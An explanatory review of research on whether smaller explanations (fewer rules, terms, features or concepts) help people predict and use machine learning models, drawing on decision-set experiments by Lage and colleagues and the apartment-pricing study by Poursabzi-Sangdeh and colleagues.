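# Whether the Size of an Explanation Predicts How Useful It Is to a Human Reader

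## What do explanation size and simulatability mean?

Interpretable machine learning is the branch of computer science that studies models a person can follow and ways to explain models that nobody can follow directly. A machine learning model is a procedure, learned from past data, that turns an input into an output. For example, a bank's model might take three facts about a loan applicant and return "approve" or "refuse". An explanation is whatever a person sees in order to learn how the model reaches its outputs. It can be the model itself if that is short enough to read, a simplified copy of it, a list of the facts that most affected the output, or a paragraph of text. Much of the field assumes that a smaller explanation is easier to use, and researchers build that assumption into their algorithms by penalizing each extra rule, feature or word. Testing the assumption requires defining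 how size is measured and what the reader is supposed to do with the explanation.

### One loan model, several sizes

Suppose the bank lends to anyone who earns at least $30,000 a year, owes less than $10,000 and has never defaulted on a loan. We can write this policy as a decision set, an unordered collection of if-then rules. In *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016), each rule pairs a label (here "approve" or "refuse") with one or more conditions, or terms, that must all hold. An input that satisfies exactly one rule gets that rule's label. An input that satisfies none gets a default label, which the designer picks in advance, and a tie-breaking function picks the label for any input that satisfies several.

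The loan model fits into a single rule, the "approval rule":

- If income is at least $30,000 and debt is below $10,000 and past default is no, then approve. Otherwise refuse.

It also fits into three "refusal rules":

- If income is below $30,000, then refuse.
- If debt is at least $10,000, then refuse.
- If past default is yes, then refuse.
- Otherwise approve.

The two decision sets agree on every possible applicant. Someone with a low income and a past default satisfies two refusal rules, but both rules give the same label, so the tie-break makes no difference.

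A decision tree puts the same content into a sequence of questions. The tree here starts with "any past default?" and returns "refuse" if the answer is yes. If not, it goes on to income and then to debt. Each question and each final answer is a node, and the depth is the largest number of questions on any path to an answer. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. For this bank, each of the three conditions could be worth one point, with approval at three points. Features are the inputs a model uses, and all four versions use the same three.

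| Count | Approval rule | Refusal rules | Tree | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 1 | 3 | – | – |
| Terms per rule | 3 | 1 | – | – |
| Terms in total | 3 | 3 | – | – |
| Features | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nodes | – | – | 7 | – |
| Depth | – | – | 3 | – |
| Words, as written above | 20 | 24 | – | – |

The approval rule is the smaller explanation by number of rules, but it is three times as large as the other by terms per rule. The two explanations have the same total number of terms and the same number of features. Both columns describe the same model, written in different ways.

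The measured size also depends on how length is counted. If someone joins the refusal rules with "else", they become a decision list, in which a rule applies only when all the rules above it have failed. Lakkaraju and colleagues count the length of a rule in such a list as its own terms plus those of every rule before it, since the reader has to get past them. The three refusal rules then have lengths of one, two and three, so the average doubles from one to two even though no terms were added. In their experiments with human readers, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, separately varied the number of lines in a decision set and the number of terms in the output part of each line. They chose the output part because readers could skim the input conditions for a relevant word but had to process the outputs completely. The effort a term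 takes to read may therefore depend on where it appears in the line.

Size is even harder to compare across different kinds of explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, ask how to compare a model with few features to a model with few prototypes, which are typical past cases shown to the reader as examples. A single prototype can hold far more information than a single feature, and a count of parts does not reflect this difference.

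### What readers do, and what experimenters record

Suppose an applicant earns $40,000, owes $12,000 and has never defaulted. In forward simulation, the reader gets the explanation and this input and has to state the model's output, whether or not it is a sensible decision. The answer here is "refuse", because of the debt. In verification, the reader also gets a proposed output and has to judge whether it matches the model's. If the proposed output is "approve", the correct answer is that it doesn't match.

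Counterfactual simulation comes in more than one form. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a reader who sees the explanation, the input and the output, and must say what would have to change to get a different output. For this applicant, debt would have to fall below $10,000. Lage and colleagues made the change themselves and asked whether it would alter the correctness of a proposed output, such as whether "approve" would become right if the debt were $8,000. The first task looks harder with the same explanation, because the reader has to search for the change rather than check a specific one and answer yes or no.

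Lage and colleagues recorded three outcomes that recur throughout this literature: accuracy (whether the answer was correct), response time and rated difficulty. They measured response time from when the task appeared until the participant pressed the submit button, and participants rated difficulty on a five-point scale. A longer rule set can change one outcome without changing another, since a careful reader may take twice as long over it and still get everything right. Accuracy itself is measured in different ways. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) scores the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and notes that an earlier study of linear models measured how far people's numerical estimates fell from the true output. There is no standard protocol, so two experiments that both report "simulatability"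 may have measured rather different things.

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how close they come to real use. An application-grounded evaluation tests real users on a real task, such as loan officers looking for wrongful refusals. A human-grounded evaluation tests people on a simplified task, so lay participants can take part. Examples include forward simulation, counterfactual simulation, and asking people which of two explanations is better. A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal quantity as a proxy for explanation quality. A typical proxy is the number of rules.

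They attach a condition to that last kind. A researcher who shows that a new method yields sparser models than its rivals is assuming that "someone has run human experiments" to justify optimising for sparsity. They allow proxies for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical, but otherwise the value of a rule count depends on the human evidence for it.

### Stepping through a model and predicting a hidden one

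The word "simulatability" covers two abilities. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, used it to mean that a person can contemplate the entire model at once. Given the input and the model's parameters, the person should be able to step through every calculation and arrive at the prediction in reasonable time. All four versions of the loan model meet this standard easily. Lipton acknowledged that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thought the limits of human cognition would keep disagreement about it within several orders of magnitude.

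By this definition, no type of model is inherently readable. A linear model with thousands of weights, an unwieldy rule list or a very deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton made this point when many papers assumed that linear models were readable. He also distinguished the size of a whole model from the size of the part used for a single prediction. A tree with ten questions on every path contains 1,023 questions in total, but only ten apply to any one applicant. In the loan tree, an applicant with a past default needs just one. The total presumably matters to someone auditing the bank's whole policy, while the length of the path matters to someone checking a single refusal.

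In the later sense, the reader sees an explanation of the model, but not the model itself, and tries to predict what the model will do. Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022) ran an experiment of this type in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*. Their language model had 220 million parameters, too many for any participant to step through. It answered questions that seem to need two facts, such as who the mother of a certain company's co-founder is. Fifty participants judged whether it had answered correctly on 100 questions, half of which it had got right. They were right 58.2% of the time when they saw only the question and the model's answer, and 63.5% of the time when they also saw two simpler sub-questions with the model's answers to those.

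When shown the sub-questions without their answers, participants scored 56.6%, which was not significantly different from the score with no explanation. Extra text helped here only when it contained information about the model. The gain was modest, and the task was looser than forward simulation because participants predicted only whether the model was right, not what it would answer.

In Lipton's sense, the explanation is the model, so a reader who makes no slips always gets the correct output. A longer explanation can take more time and effort, and it can cause slips. In the later sense, a reader can follow the explanation perfectly and still be wrong about the system. Suppose the bank's real system also refuses anyone with less than two years in their job, and the approval rule is a simplified copy that leaves this out. The omission makes the rule shorter and easier to apply, but readers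 who apply it correctly will wrongly predict approval for recent hires who satisfy it.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. If the bank's system based its decisions on postcode, and postcode was correlated with income and debt, the approval rule could match nearly all of those decisions and still be unfaithful.

### Where the preference for small explanations came from

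The psychology paper usually cited on this subject is *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956). Lage and colleagues, for instance, cite it for the idea that explanations should respect some limit on capacity. Miller reported that people can hold about seven items in immediate memory, but he concluded that the limit is on the number of chunks, the familiar units into which a person groups the material, and depends hardly at all on how much each chunk contains. In an experiment he describes, listeners heard lists at one item per second and could repeat back about nine binary digits or about five random one-syllable words. A word carries roughly three times the information of a decimal digit, so if total information set the limit, a person who can recall seven decimal digits should recall only two or three words. Miller's colleague Sidney Smith practiced regrouping binary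 digits into larger units and raised his own span to about 40 digits.

This is weak support for a cap on the number of rules or terms. In the loan model, it suggests that a loan officer who already thinks of "low debt, decent income, clean record" as one thing, a sound applicant, holds one chunk where a newcomer holds three, and that counting terms on the page won't show how many chunks a reader holds. Miller's listeners also had to remember a list after it was gone, whereas the reader of a rule set can usually look back at it. Miller himself suspected that all the sevens he had collected were "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

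In machine learning the preference took the form of penalties. Lakkaraju and colleagues wrote that there is "a cognitive limit on how complex a model can be" while remaining understandable, and turned this into an objective for the learning algorithm to maximise:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{7} \lambda_i f_i(R)$$

Here $R$ is a candidate decision set, each $f_i$ scores one desirable property, and each weight $\lambda_i$ sets how much that property counts. Two of the seven scores measure accuracy. The other five are higher when a set has few rules, few terms in total, little overlap between rules with the same label, little overlap between rules with different labels, and at least one rule for every label. The score for few rules is $f_1(R) = |S| - \text{size}(R)$, where $|S|$ is the number of candidate sets of conditions and $\text{size}(R)$ is the number of rules. With the same candidates available, the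 approval rule scores two points higher than the refusal rules on $f_1$, the same on total terms, and higher on overlap because a single rule has no other rule to overlap with.

When tuning the weights, Lakkaraju and colleagues accepted only decision sets with at most 15 rules and an average of at most 10 terms per rule. Unlike many others, they also tested people, who answered questions about decision sets 17% more accurately and 22% faster than questions about decision lists. But the experiment compared two ways of organising rules, not large and small decision sets, so it doesn't show whether 15 is the right cap or whether capping the number of rules is the right kind of limit.

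By then, size was already the usual measure. In a 2014 position paper on comprehensible classification models, Alex Freitas reviewed a large body of work that defined interpretability by model size and, according to Lage and colleagues, argued for considering other measures too. As early as 2000, Pazzani had pointed out that no study showed that people found smaller models more comprehensible.

Experiments of that kind now exist, but most explainability papers still don't test explanations on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched for papers with keywords related to explainability and found 18,254, of which 128 (0.7%) included some form of human study. That percentage is rough, because a keyword search will miss some studies and include papers that make no claim about readers. Still, recent work fits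 the pattern. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) adopts Lipton's definition of simulatability and then "ensures" the property for decision trees by limiting their depth. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared 12 ways of turning a random forest, a model that combines many trees, into something readable. They define interpretability by what an intended user can understand, but they compared the methods on complexity, similarity to the forest, predictive performance and running time, none of which they measured with users.

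A rule can meet a size limit and still be hard to follow. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (Zhang, 2025) looks for the most profitable rule for mailing out a discount, provided a sales representative can state the rule in one sentence. It treats comprehension as one divided by model complexity, and cites a claim that people do not commonly understand sentences of more than five clauses. The best three-clause rule earned 7.5% less than the best unrestricted model, or about 23 cents less per customer. That loss is known quite precisely, but how much the limit helps the reader is less clear. The winning rule is well under five clauses, yet it joins a condition about Christmas spending to a negated condition about spring spending with "and", then adds a third condition with "or", so the reader has to work out which pair belongs together.

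## What happens when a rule set gets longer or gains new concepts?

A designer who decides which parts of a rule set to penalize needs to know which additions slow readers most. Lage and colleagues measured this for decision sets. They wrote rule sets by hand, varied one or two properties at a time, and timed people answering questions from them. Longer rule sets slowed people by only about a second per line. New intermediate concepts slowed them more. The researchers had expected naming those concepts to help, but it slowed people further.

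### Aliens, recipes and medicines

People who already know a subject can answer questions about a rule set without reading it. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, found this in a pilot study with rules about diabetes. Participants could answer by intuition, so the researchers renamed features such as age and body mass index after minerals. Lage and colleagues avoided the problem by using rules about fictional aliens. In their recipe domain, a machine learning system had supposedly learned what each alien likes to eat in various settings, such as at the weekend or when laughing. In their clinical domain, it had supposedly learned which drugs suit each alien's symptoms. They meant the recipe domain to feel low-stakes and the clinical domain to feel high-stakes. Every question involved a new alien, so participants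 had no reason to apply what they had learned from earlier questions.

A longer technical report on the same experiments, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), contains a small rule set from the recipe domain. With "if", "then" and brackets added, it is:

- If calm, or (nodding and sunny), then spices, or (vegetables and grains).
- If (rainy and grumpy), or calm, then dairy or vegetables.

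The input clause, before "then", described the alien's situation, and the output clause, after "then", described what would satisfy the alien. A dictionary on the same screen listed the foods in each group, such as bagels, rice and pasta under grains.

As a made-up example that fits the two rules, suppose an alien is nodding and grumpy, and the weather is sunny. The first rule applies because the alien is nodding and it is sunny. The second doesn't, because the alien isn't calm and there is no rain. In forward simulation, the participant ticks food groups that would satisfy the alien, either spices or both vegetables and grains. In verification, the screen also shows a recommended meal. If the meal is cinnamon, which is a spice, the correct answer is that the alien would be satisfied. The counterfactual task replaces one of the observations. If "sunny" becomes "rainy", the second rule applies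 instead of the first, and the alien now wants dairy or vegetables. Cinnamon would no longer satisfy the alien, so the correct answer is that its satisfaction would change.

Lage and colleagues ran three experiments in each domain. One varied the size of the rule set, which had 2, 5 or 10 lines and 2 or 5 terms in each output clause. Another varied how often the conditions describing the alien appeared in the rule set, from 2 to 5 times. The third varied the number of cognitive chunks, which are intermediate concepts built from several input conditions. The rule sets had 1, 3 or 5 chunks, either explicit or implicit.

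Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, a forerunner by largely the same group, give an example of a chunk. For one alien, "windy" stands for "checking the news or coughing". An explicit chunk has a name and a line that defines it. In simplified form:

- If checking the news or coughing, then windy.
- If weekend and windy, then fruit and grains.

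An implicit chunk has no name, and its conditions appear in full wherever the rule set needs them:

- If weekend and (checking the news or coughing), then fruit and grains.

Each of the six experiments recruited 150 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and nobody took part in more than one. Participants saw every combination of levels in their experiment once with each task, so the size and chunk experiments each had 18 questions.

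### Seconds per line, term and chunk

Lage and colleagues analysed the response times of correct answers only, and subtracted each participant's average to remove differences between fast and slow readers. They then fitted a linear regression, which estimates how much each factor adds to an outcome while holding the other measured factors fixed. The regression treated task type as a separate factor, so the increases in response time below are averages over the three tasks. The last column multiplies each increase by the number of steps in the tested range.

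| Increase | Seconds per step (clinical / recipe) | Range | Seconds over the range (clinical / recipe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 1.17 / 1.01 | 2 to 10 | 9.4 / 8.1 |
| Terms in each output clause | 2.35 / 1.57 | 2 to 5 | 7.1 / 4.7 |
| Cognitive chunks | 6.04 / 5.88 | 1 to 5 | 24.2 / 23.5 |
| Repetitions of the alien's conditions | 1.90 / 0.88 | 2 to 5 | 5.7 / 2.7 |

Going from two lines to ten adds 9.4 seconds in the clinical domain (8 lines at 1.17 seconds each). Going from one chunk to five adds 24.2 seconds (4 chunks at 6.04 seconds each). Rule sets with implicit chunks were faster to use than those with explicit chunks, by 13.0 seconds in the clinical domain and 7.9 seconds in the recipe domain.

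Larger rule sets slowed participants noticeably, but response time seems to have grown far less than in proportion to the text. The smallest rule set in the size experiment had two lines with two output terms each (4 in all), and the largest had ten lines with five each (50 in all). By the regression, a question about the largest took 16.4 seconds longer than one about the smallest in the clinical domain and 12.8 seconds longer in the recipe domain. Participants took about 19 minutes on average for a whole session, including the tutorial, or roughly a minute per question.

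Changing the question slowed people at least as much. In the size experiment, counterfactual questions took 21.0 seconds longer than forward simulation in the clinical domain and 13.7 seconds longer in the recipe domain. Based on the measured time per line, adding 14 to 18 lines would cause a similar delay. Lage and colleagues suspect that participants worked out the model's output before doing the additional checking.

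Difficulty ratings mostly followed response times. Over the tested ranges, adding lines raised the rating by about 0.4 points on the five-point scale, and adding chunks raised it by 0.7 to 1.0 points. The pay may partly explain this agreement, since participants received a fixed fee and could resent slow questions simply because they lowered their hourly pay.

Lage and colleagues' table of p-values indicates that two measures of explanation size, lines and output terms, had statistically significant effects on response time only in the clinical domain. However, they write in both the conference paper and the technical report that these effects were significant only in the recipe domain. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the factor made no difference.) For lines, the p-value is 0.000014 in the clinical domain and 0.0032 in the recipe domain. For output terms,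 the values are 0.000074 and 0.038. Lage and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests to limit false alarms. With 11 factors, three outcomes and two domains, there are 66 tests, so the threshold is about 0.00076. Only the clinical p-values fall below it. The researchers very likely used this threshold, because it also reproduces the paper's count of 21 effects that were significant in at least one domain.

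The table's column headings are right, and the sentence has the domains swapped. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues), a 2018 workshop paper with the same title as the later technical report, presented the recipe results on their own, and its figures match the table's recipe column. A few other sentences in the same results section contain the same swap, including one about which domain's participants rated implicit chunks as easier. The swaps matter little for the size of the effect, because the estimates for an extra line are nearly the same in both domains. The recipe estimate would also be significant on its own without the strict correction.

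### What "larger effect" means here

Lage and colleagues conclude that chunks (new concepts) affect response time most, followed by size, and that repeated terms have relatively little effect. They advise designers to focus on the length of a rule set and on whether and how it introduces new concepts, and less on overlap between rules, which Lakkaraju and colleagues had penalised.

The ranking depends on the units. One more chunk added five to six times as much time as one more line, but a chunk and a line are not equivalent units. Going from two output terms to three adds a term to every line. The rule sets in the size experiment averaged 5.7 lines, so each step added nearly six terms, or roughly 0.3 to 0.4 seconds per added term.

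Across the full ranges tested, chunks added about 24 seconds and lines added 8 or 9, a difference too large to attribute to chance. However, that difference depends on the ranges the researchers chose. If each extra line kept adding the same delay, a rule set of 23 to 25 lines would delay readers as much as five chunks did. That is well above the cap of 15 rules that Lakkaraju and colleagues set, so chunks might still slow readers more than lines do in rule sets under such a cap. The ranking could easily reverse for a designer deciding between three chunks and 40 lines.

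The chunk experiments also varied size, because adding chunks added text. According to the technical report, every rule set had four lines, plus the lines that defined any explicit chunks. With one definition per line, going from one explicit chunk to five lengthens the rule set from five lines to nine. Implicit chunks leave the number of lines at four but make the input clauses longer. The extra lines can't explain most of the 24-second delay, because at the rate measured in the size experiment, four more lines would add only 4 or 5 seconds.

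That estimate of the time per line may be too low for these lines, though. In the size experiment, each condition describing the alien appeared three times in the rule set, whether the set had two lines or ten, so longer sets gave readers more to scan but no more matches to check. In the chunk experiments, Lage and colleagues made every chunk necessary for the answer so that participants couldn't skim. Only two of the alien's three conditions were used in the chunks, and with explicit chunks each of those two appeared only once, so some definitions in the five-chunk sets probably built on others. A participant with five chunks had to work through a series of dependent steps, whereas a participant with ten lines could skip most of the lines.

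The experiments therefore provide stronger evidence that required steps burden readers more than skippable text does than that concepts impose any special burden. A fairer comparison might count the operations (comparisons and arithmetic steps) a reader has to carry out, but Lage and colleagues don't report that count.

The evidence that repetition matters little is weaker than the ranking suggests. Working back from the p-value in the clinical domain gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.3 to 5.1 seconds per repetition. Over the tested range, three extra repetitions could add as much as 15 seconds, which is more than the estimate for eight extra lines, or no time at all. The experiment wasn't precise enough to distinguish these possibilities, so it would be premature to drop the penalty on overlapping rules because of it.

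The estimates may not extend beyond the rule sets that Lage and colleagues wrote. They made one rule set for each combination of levels, 16 in all, and reused the same logical structures in both domains with different words. If the ten-line sets happened to be unusually easy to scan, the estimate for lines would be too low in both domains. The agreement between recipes and medicines therefore shows that the results don't depend on the vocabulary or on one group of participants, but not that other rule sets of the same size would give the same results.

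### Why explicit chunks slowed readers

The researchers had predicted that names would save time, since a name is shorter than the conditions it replaces. When names added time instead, the researchers guessed that either defining new concepts makes the rule set harder to scan, or people prefer to find the answer in one long line rather than in two short ones.

The "windy" example illustrates both guesses. Suppose the alien is coughing and it is the weekend. With the explicit chunk, the reader finds "coughing" in the definition, learns that it counts as "windy", and then has to search the rules again for "windy", which isn't listed among the alien's conditions. With the implicit chunk, "coughing" and "weekend" are on the same line, next to the answer.

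Extra lines explain part of the gap. The rule sets with explicit chunks averaged three more lines than those with implicit ones, which would add 3.0 to 3.5 seconds at the rate found in the size experiment. The gap was 7.9 seconds in one domain and 13.0 in the other, even though the implicit sets had longer lines. The rest comes from using a definition, presumably because readers must do a second search or keep the name in mind.

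Scanning can take that much time. Yuan and colleagues recruited 338 people to answer questions about the same 18 rules in different layouts. In an ordinary text list, a feature such as calcium can appear anywhere in a line, while the aligned layout gave each feature its own column. Alignment cut the average time for one type of question by about 18 seconds, from over 40, and the time for another type by about 7 seconds. Accuracy hardly changed. The questions that became faster to answer were of the form "what is the most common prediction for rules that match a person with high calcium?", which require more searching than applying a model to a single case. Because the rules were the same in every layout, a count of rules or terms would have predicted no difference.

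This makes the scanning guess plausible, but Yuan and colleagues' rules had no named concepts. Lage and colleagues suggest testing it more directly by highlighting where the alien's conditions appear. If the gap between explicit and implicit chunks disappeared, scanning would be the likely cause. If it stayed, the effort of following a definition would be a more likely cause.

The names in these experiments also had little chance to help. "Windy" is an odd label for checking the news or coughing, so readers could not guess its meaning. Each name occurred only twice outside its definition, so it saved little text. And because every question came with a new alien, nobody could learn a name once and benefit from it later, as a loan officer who reads "sound applicant" every day could. Lage and colleagues call for experiments that vary how familiar a concept is and how often it appears in the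 rule set.

In an older experiment, reported in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues gave 78 students short logic programs that defined family relations. Some versions included a helper concept equivalent to "parent" under the uninformative label "p1". The helper cut the great-grandparent program from eight rules to three but lengthened the grandfather program from two rules to three. It didn't improve the students' answers in general. It raised scores on the great-grandparent program only when meaningless labels also replaced "mother" and "father" and the students answered the questions before being asked what the program meant, and the evidence for that improvement was weak (p = 0.09).

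Recognising the concept seemed to matter more. Students who correctly named the great-grandparent program answered 6.8 of 7 questions correctly on average, against 5.8 for students who gave a wrong name. Stronger students may do better at both naming and answering, so this doesn't prove that recognition helps. Schmid and colleagues also told some students to think of a name before they answered, but this brought no general improvement.

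### Accuracy, and who took part

In the experiments of Lage and colleagues, no type of complexity significantly affected accuracy. The researchers told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so any difficulty would show up mainly in response times rather than errors. The result is therefore weak evidence that people handle ten lines as reliably as two. In pilot studies, time limits had led to much lower accuracy. A loan officer with a queue of customers may be more like the pilot participants than those in the main experiments.

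Accuracy fell as the number of output terms rose in both domains, though neither result was significant after correction. In the clinical domain, the logistic regression, which estimates how a factor changes the odds of a correct answer, implies that going from two terms to five cuts those odds by about a third. Someone who would otherwise be right 90% of the time would be right about 86% of the time. This effect could be noise, but it could also matter in practice. The estimates for the number of lines were close to zero.

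The type of task had a much clearer effect. By the same kind of calculation, a participant in the size experiment with a 90% chance of answering a forward simulation question correctly would have had a 62% to 69% chance on a counterfactual one.

The participants were also a selected group. Only 367 of the 900 recruits (41%) met the inclusion criteria. Everyone began with three practice questions, and anyone who made a mistake got three more. Lage and colleagues kept only people who answered every question in one of the two sets correctly. They also removed six people who had spent more than five minutes on a single question. They reasoned that real users of such models would have training, which a short online study can't provide, so they looked for people with a basic competence in logic. That is reasonable for a study of expert users, but it means the results describe people who could already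 work with decision sets, and long rule sets may cause the most trouble for everyone else.

Using response times from correct answers alone adds to the problem. If a long rule set confuses some readers into answering incorrectly, their times are left out, and the average covers only the readers who coped. The figure of one second per line is best read as the time each line adds for a capable and careful reader who answers correctly.

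### The earlier study and later evidence

Narayanan and colleagues had used the same alien domains a year earlier, but asked only verification questions. They recruited 600 people and kept 452. Their participants were also faster with implicit chunks, by 12 to 15 seconds, so this surprising result appeared in both studies.

The earlier study does not support ranking chunks above size. Each line added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds to response time, about three times as much as in the later study, and each chunk added 4.6 to 8.4 seconds. Going from 2 to 10 lines therefore added 26 seconds in the clinical domain and 30 in the recipe domain, while going from 1 to 5 chunks added 18 and 34. Size had the larger effect in the clinical domain, and the two effects were close in the recipe domain. Narayanan and colleagues wrote that additional lines produced the biggest increases in response time. The change of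 tasks may explain some of the difference between the studies, but it's unclear why each line added so much less time in the later one.

In the earlier study, accuracy in the clinical domain fell as lines increased and rose as chunks increased. These were the only two effects on accuracy that passed the threshold of about 0.0017, corrected for the 30 tests in the study's table. The researchers suggest that some kinds of complexity push people into slower, more careful thinking. If so, the feature that delays readers most could also protect them from mistakes, and penalizing it to save time might reduce accuracy. The later experiments did not reproduce either effect.

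These two studies share most of their researchers, their recruitment site and their aliens, so they are not independent tests. No other group seems to have repeated the comparison of explicit and implicit chunks. The closest independent evidence on size comes from Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*. They generated logical explanations for the actions of artificial decision-makers in highway driving, emergency triage and the game of chopsticks, and measured how quickly, accurately and confidently people understood them. Formula size and negated connectives, as in "not (A and B)", both significantly affected comprehension. Other formal properties usually associated with interpretability were poor predictors.

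Booth and colleagues also found that the domain made a significant difference. Lage and colleagues had reported consistent trends across recipes and medicines, but they had designed those two domains to match, with identical logic and aliens that participants knew nothing about. Driving and triage differ in both logic and vocabulary, and people already have expectations about each domain. The effect of each added line in one domain may therefore not carry over to another.

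## Does a smaller model help people follow good advice and catch mistakes?

The experiments on decision sets measured how well people could work out a model's output. A loan officer who can do that still has to decide whether to accept the output, and may ignore it when it is right or trust it when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants, on how well people predicted a model's output, how closely they followed it, and how well they corrected its mistakes. The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data. People predicted a model's output best when the model was small and they could see its workings. But they did not follow that model more closely than a large one whose workings were hidden, and seeing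 a model's workings made them worse at correcting one of its mistakes.

### Two features or eight, visible or hidden

Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments in one New York neighborhood with help from a linear model. The screen always listed the same eight features of each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The model used only bathrooms and square footage for some participants and all eight features for others. Its weights were either visible or hidden. When they were hidden, participants could still see which features the model used. The first two experiments also had a group with no model.

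The visible two-feature model was:

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

An apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet comes to $1,015,000, which participants saw as $1.0 million because the researchers rounded predictions to the nearest $100,000. To build the eight-feature model, they kept the weights for bathrooms and square footage and fitted weights for the other six features. They then picked apartments for which both models gave the same rounded price, with one exception near the end of the test. All four groups therefore got nearly the same advice, and only its presentation differed. Larger models are often more accurate in practice, so without this matching it would be hard to tell whether people were responding to a model's size or its quality.

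In the first experiment, 1,250 people from Mechanical Turk practiced on ten apartments and learned the actual price of each. They then went through twelve new ones. For each, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the selling price. The researchers measured three outcomes:

- **Simulation error** is $|m - u_m|$, the gap between the model's prediction $m$ and the participant's guess at that prediction, $u_m$.
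- **Deviation** is $|m - u_a|$, the gap between the model's prediction and the participant's own estimate of the price, $u_a$. On the ten ordinary apartments, a small deviation means that the participant followed the model.
- **Correction of mistakes** is the same gap on the last two apartments, whose odd layouts led the model to price them far too high. A large gap here suggests that the participant noticed.

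A presentation that simply makes people agree with the model more will therefore do well on deviation and badly on correction.

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices about a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused participants. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report these averages for the ordinary apartments, in thousands of dollars. The price error is the gap between a participant's own estimate and the selling price.

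| Outcome | Visible, 2 features | Visible, 8 features | Hidden, 2 features | Hidden, 8 features | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation error, experiment 1 | 132 | 261 | 206 | 239 | – |
| Deviation, experiment 1 | 155 | 164 | 144 | 151 | – |
| Price error, experiment 1 | 233 | 248 | 232 | 234 | 331 |
| Simulation error, experiment 2 | 12 | 26 | 20 | 22 | – |
| Deviation, experiment 2 | 14 | 16 | 14 | 14 | – |
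| Price error, experiment 2 | 22 | 26 | 23 | 23 | 31 |

### Predicting the model

As the researchers had predicted, simulation error was lowest for the visible two-feature model (p < 0.001 in both experiments). But the average error was still $132,000, which is large for a formula with two multiplications. Anyone who did the arithmetic would be off by at most $50,000 because of rounding, so many participants must have estimated instead.

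The number of features mattered much more when people could see the model's weights. Going from two features to eight nearly doubled the simulation error when the weights were visible, but raised it by only 16% when they were hidden. Showing the weights reduced the error by $74,000 with two features and increased it by $22,000 with eight. Cutting a model's features may therefore do little to make it predictable if nobody will see its weights.

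The researchers decided only after seeing the results to test whether the visible eight-feature model was harder to predict than the rest. They compared it with the other three models combined, including the visible two-feature model, which was very easy to predict. The difference from the hidden eight-feature model alone is less clear-cut. The published statistics imply that it is about twice its standard error in the first experiment and about three times in the second. Showing eight weights probably made the model harder to predict, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that showing two weights helped.

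The number of weights may not be the only cause. In the eight-feature model, total rooms had a negative weight because it overlaps with bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that this might have confused participants or looked to them like an error.

### Following the model

On the ordinary apartments, participants would have done better to copy the model. Its rounded predictions missed the actual prices by about $165,000 on average, based on the apartment data in the paper's appendix. Participants with a model missed by $232,000 to $248,000, still much less than the $331,000 for participants without one.

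The researchers had expected people to follow the visible two-feature model more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, but they found no significant difference in either experiment (p = 0.50 and p = 0.63). The first experiment was large enough to make this result informative. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from $9,000 closer to the model to $18,000 further away, for apartments that cost $1.2 million on average. Participants in that experiment still reported slightly more confidence in the small visible model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. This difference was not significant in the second experiment.

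People may also have had a reason to distrust the smaller model, which used only two of the eight facts they could see about each apartment. Someone with information the model lacks can be right to overrule it. Psychologists call this the broken leg problem, after the example of a model that predicts well whether people will go to the cinema but has no data on who has just broken a leg. Nobody told the participants that the other six facts added almost nothing to accuracy in this case.

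For the third experiment, with 1,000 new people, the researchers switched to a standard measure called weight of advice:

$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the participant's estimate before seeing the model's prediction and $u_2$ is the estimate afterwards. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.0 million and moves to $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

In a small pilot, people with the visible two-feature model began to make initial estimates close to predictions they had not yet seen. They had apparently learned how much a bathroom and a square foot added to the model's predictions, and applied this to new apartments. The researchers therefore collected all the initial estimates before introducing the model. The main experiments did not measure this possible benefit of small visible models.

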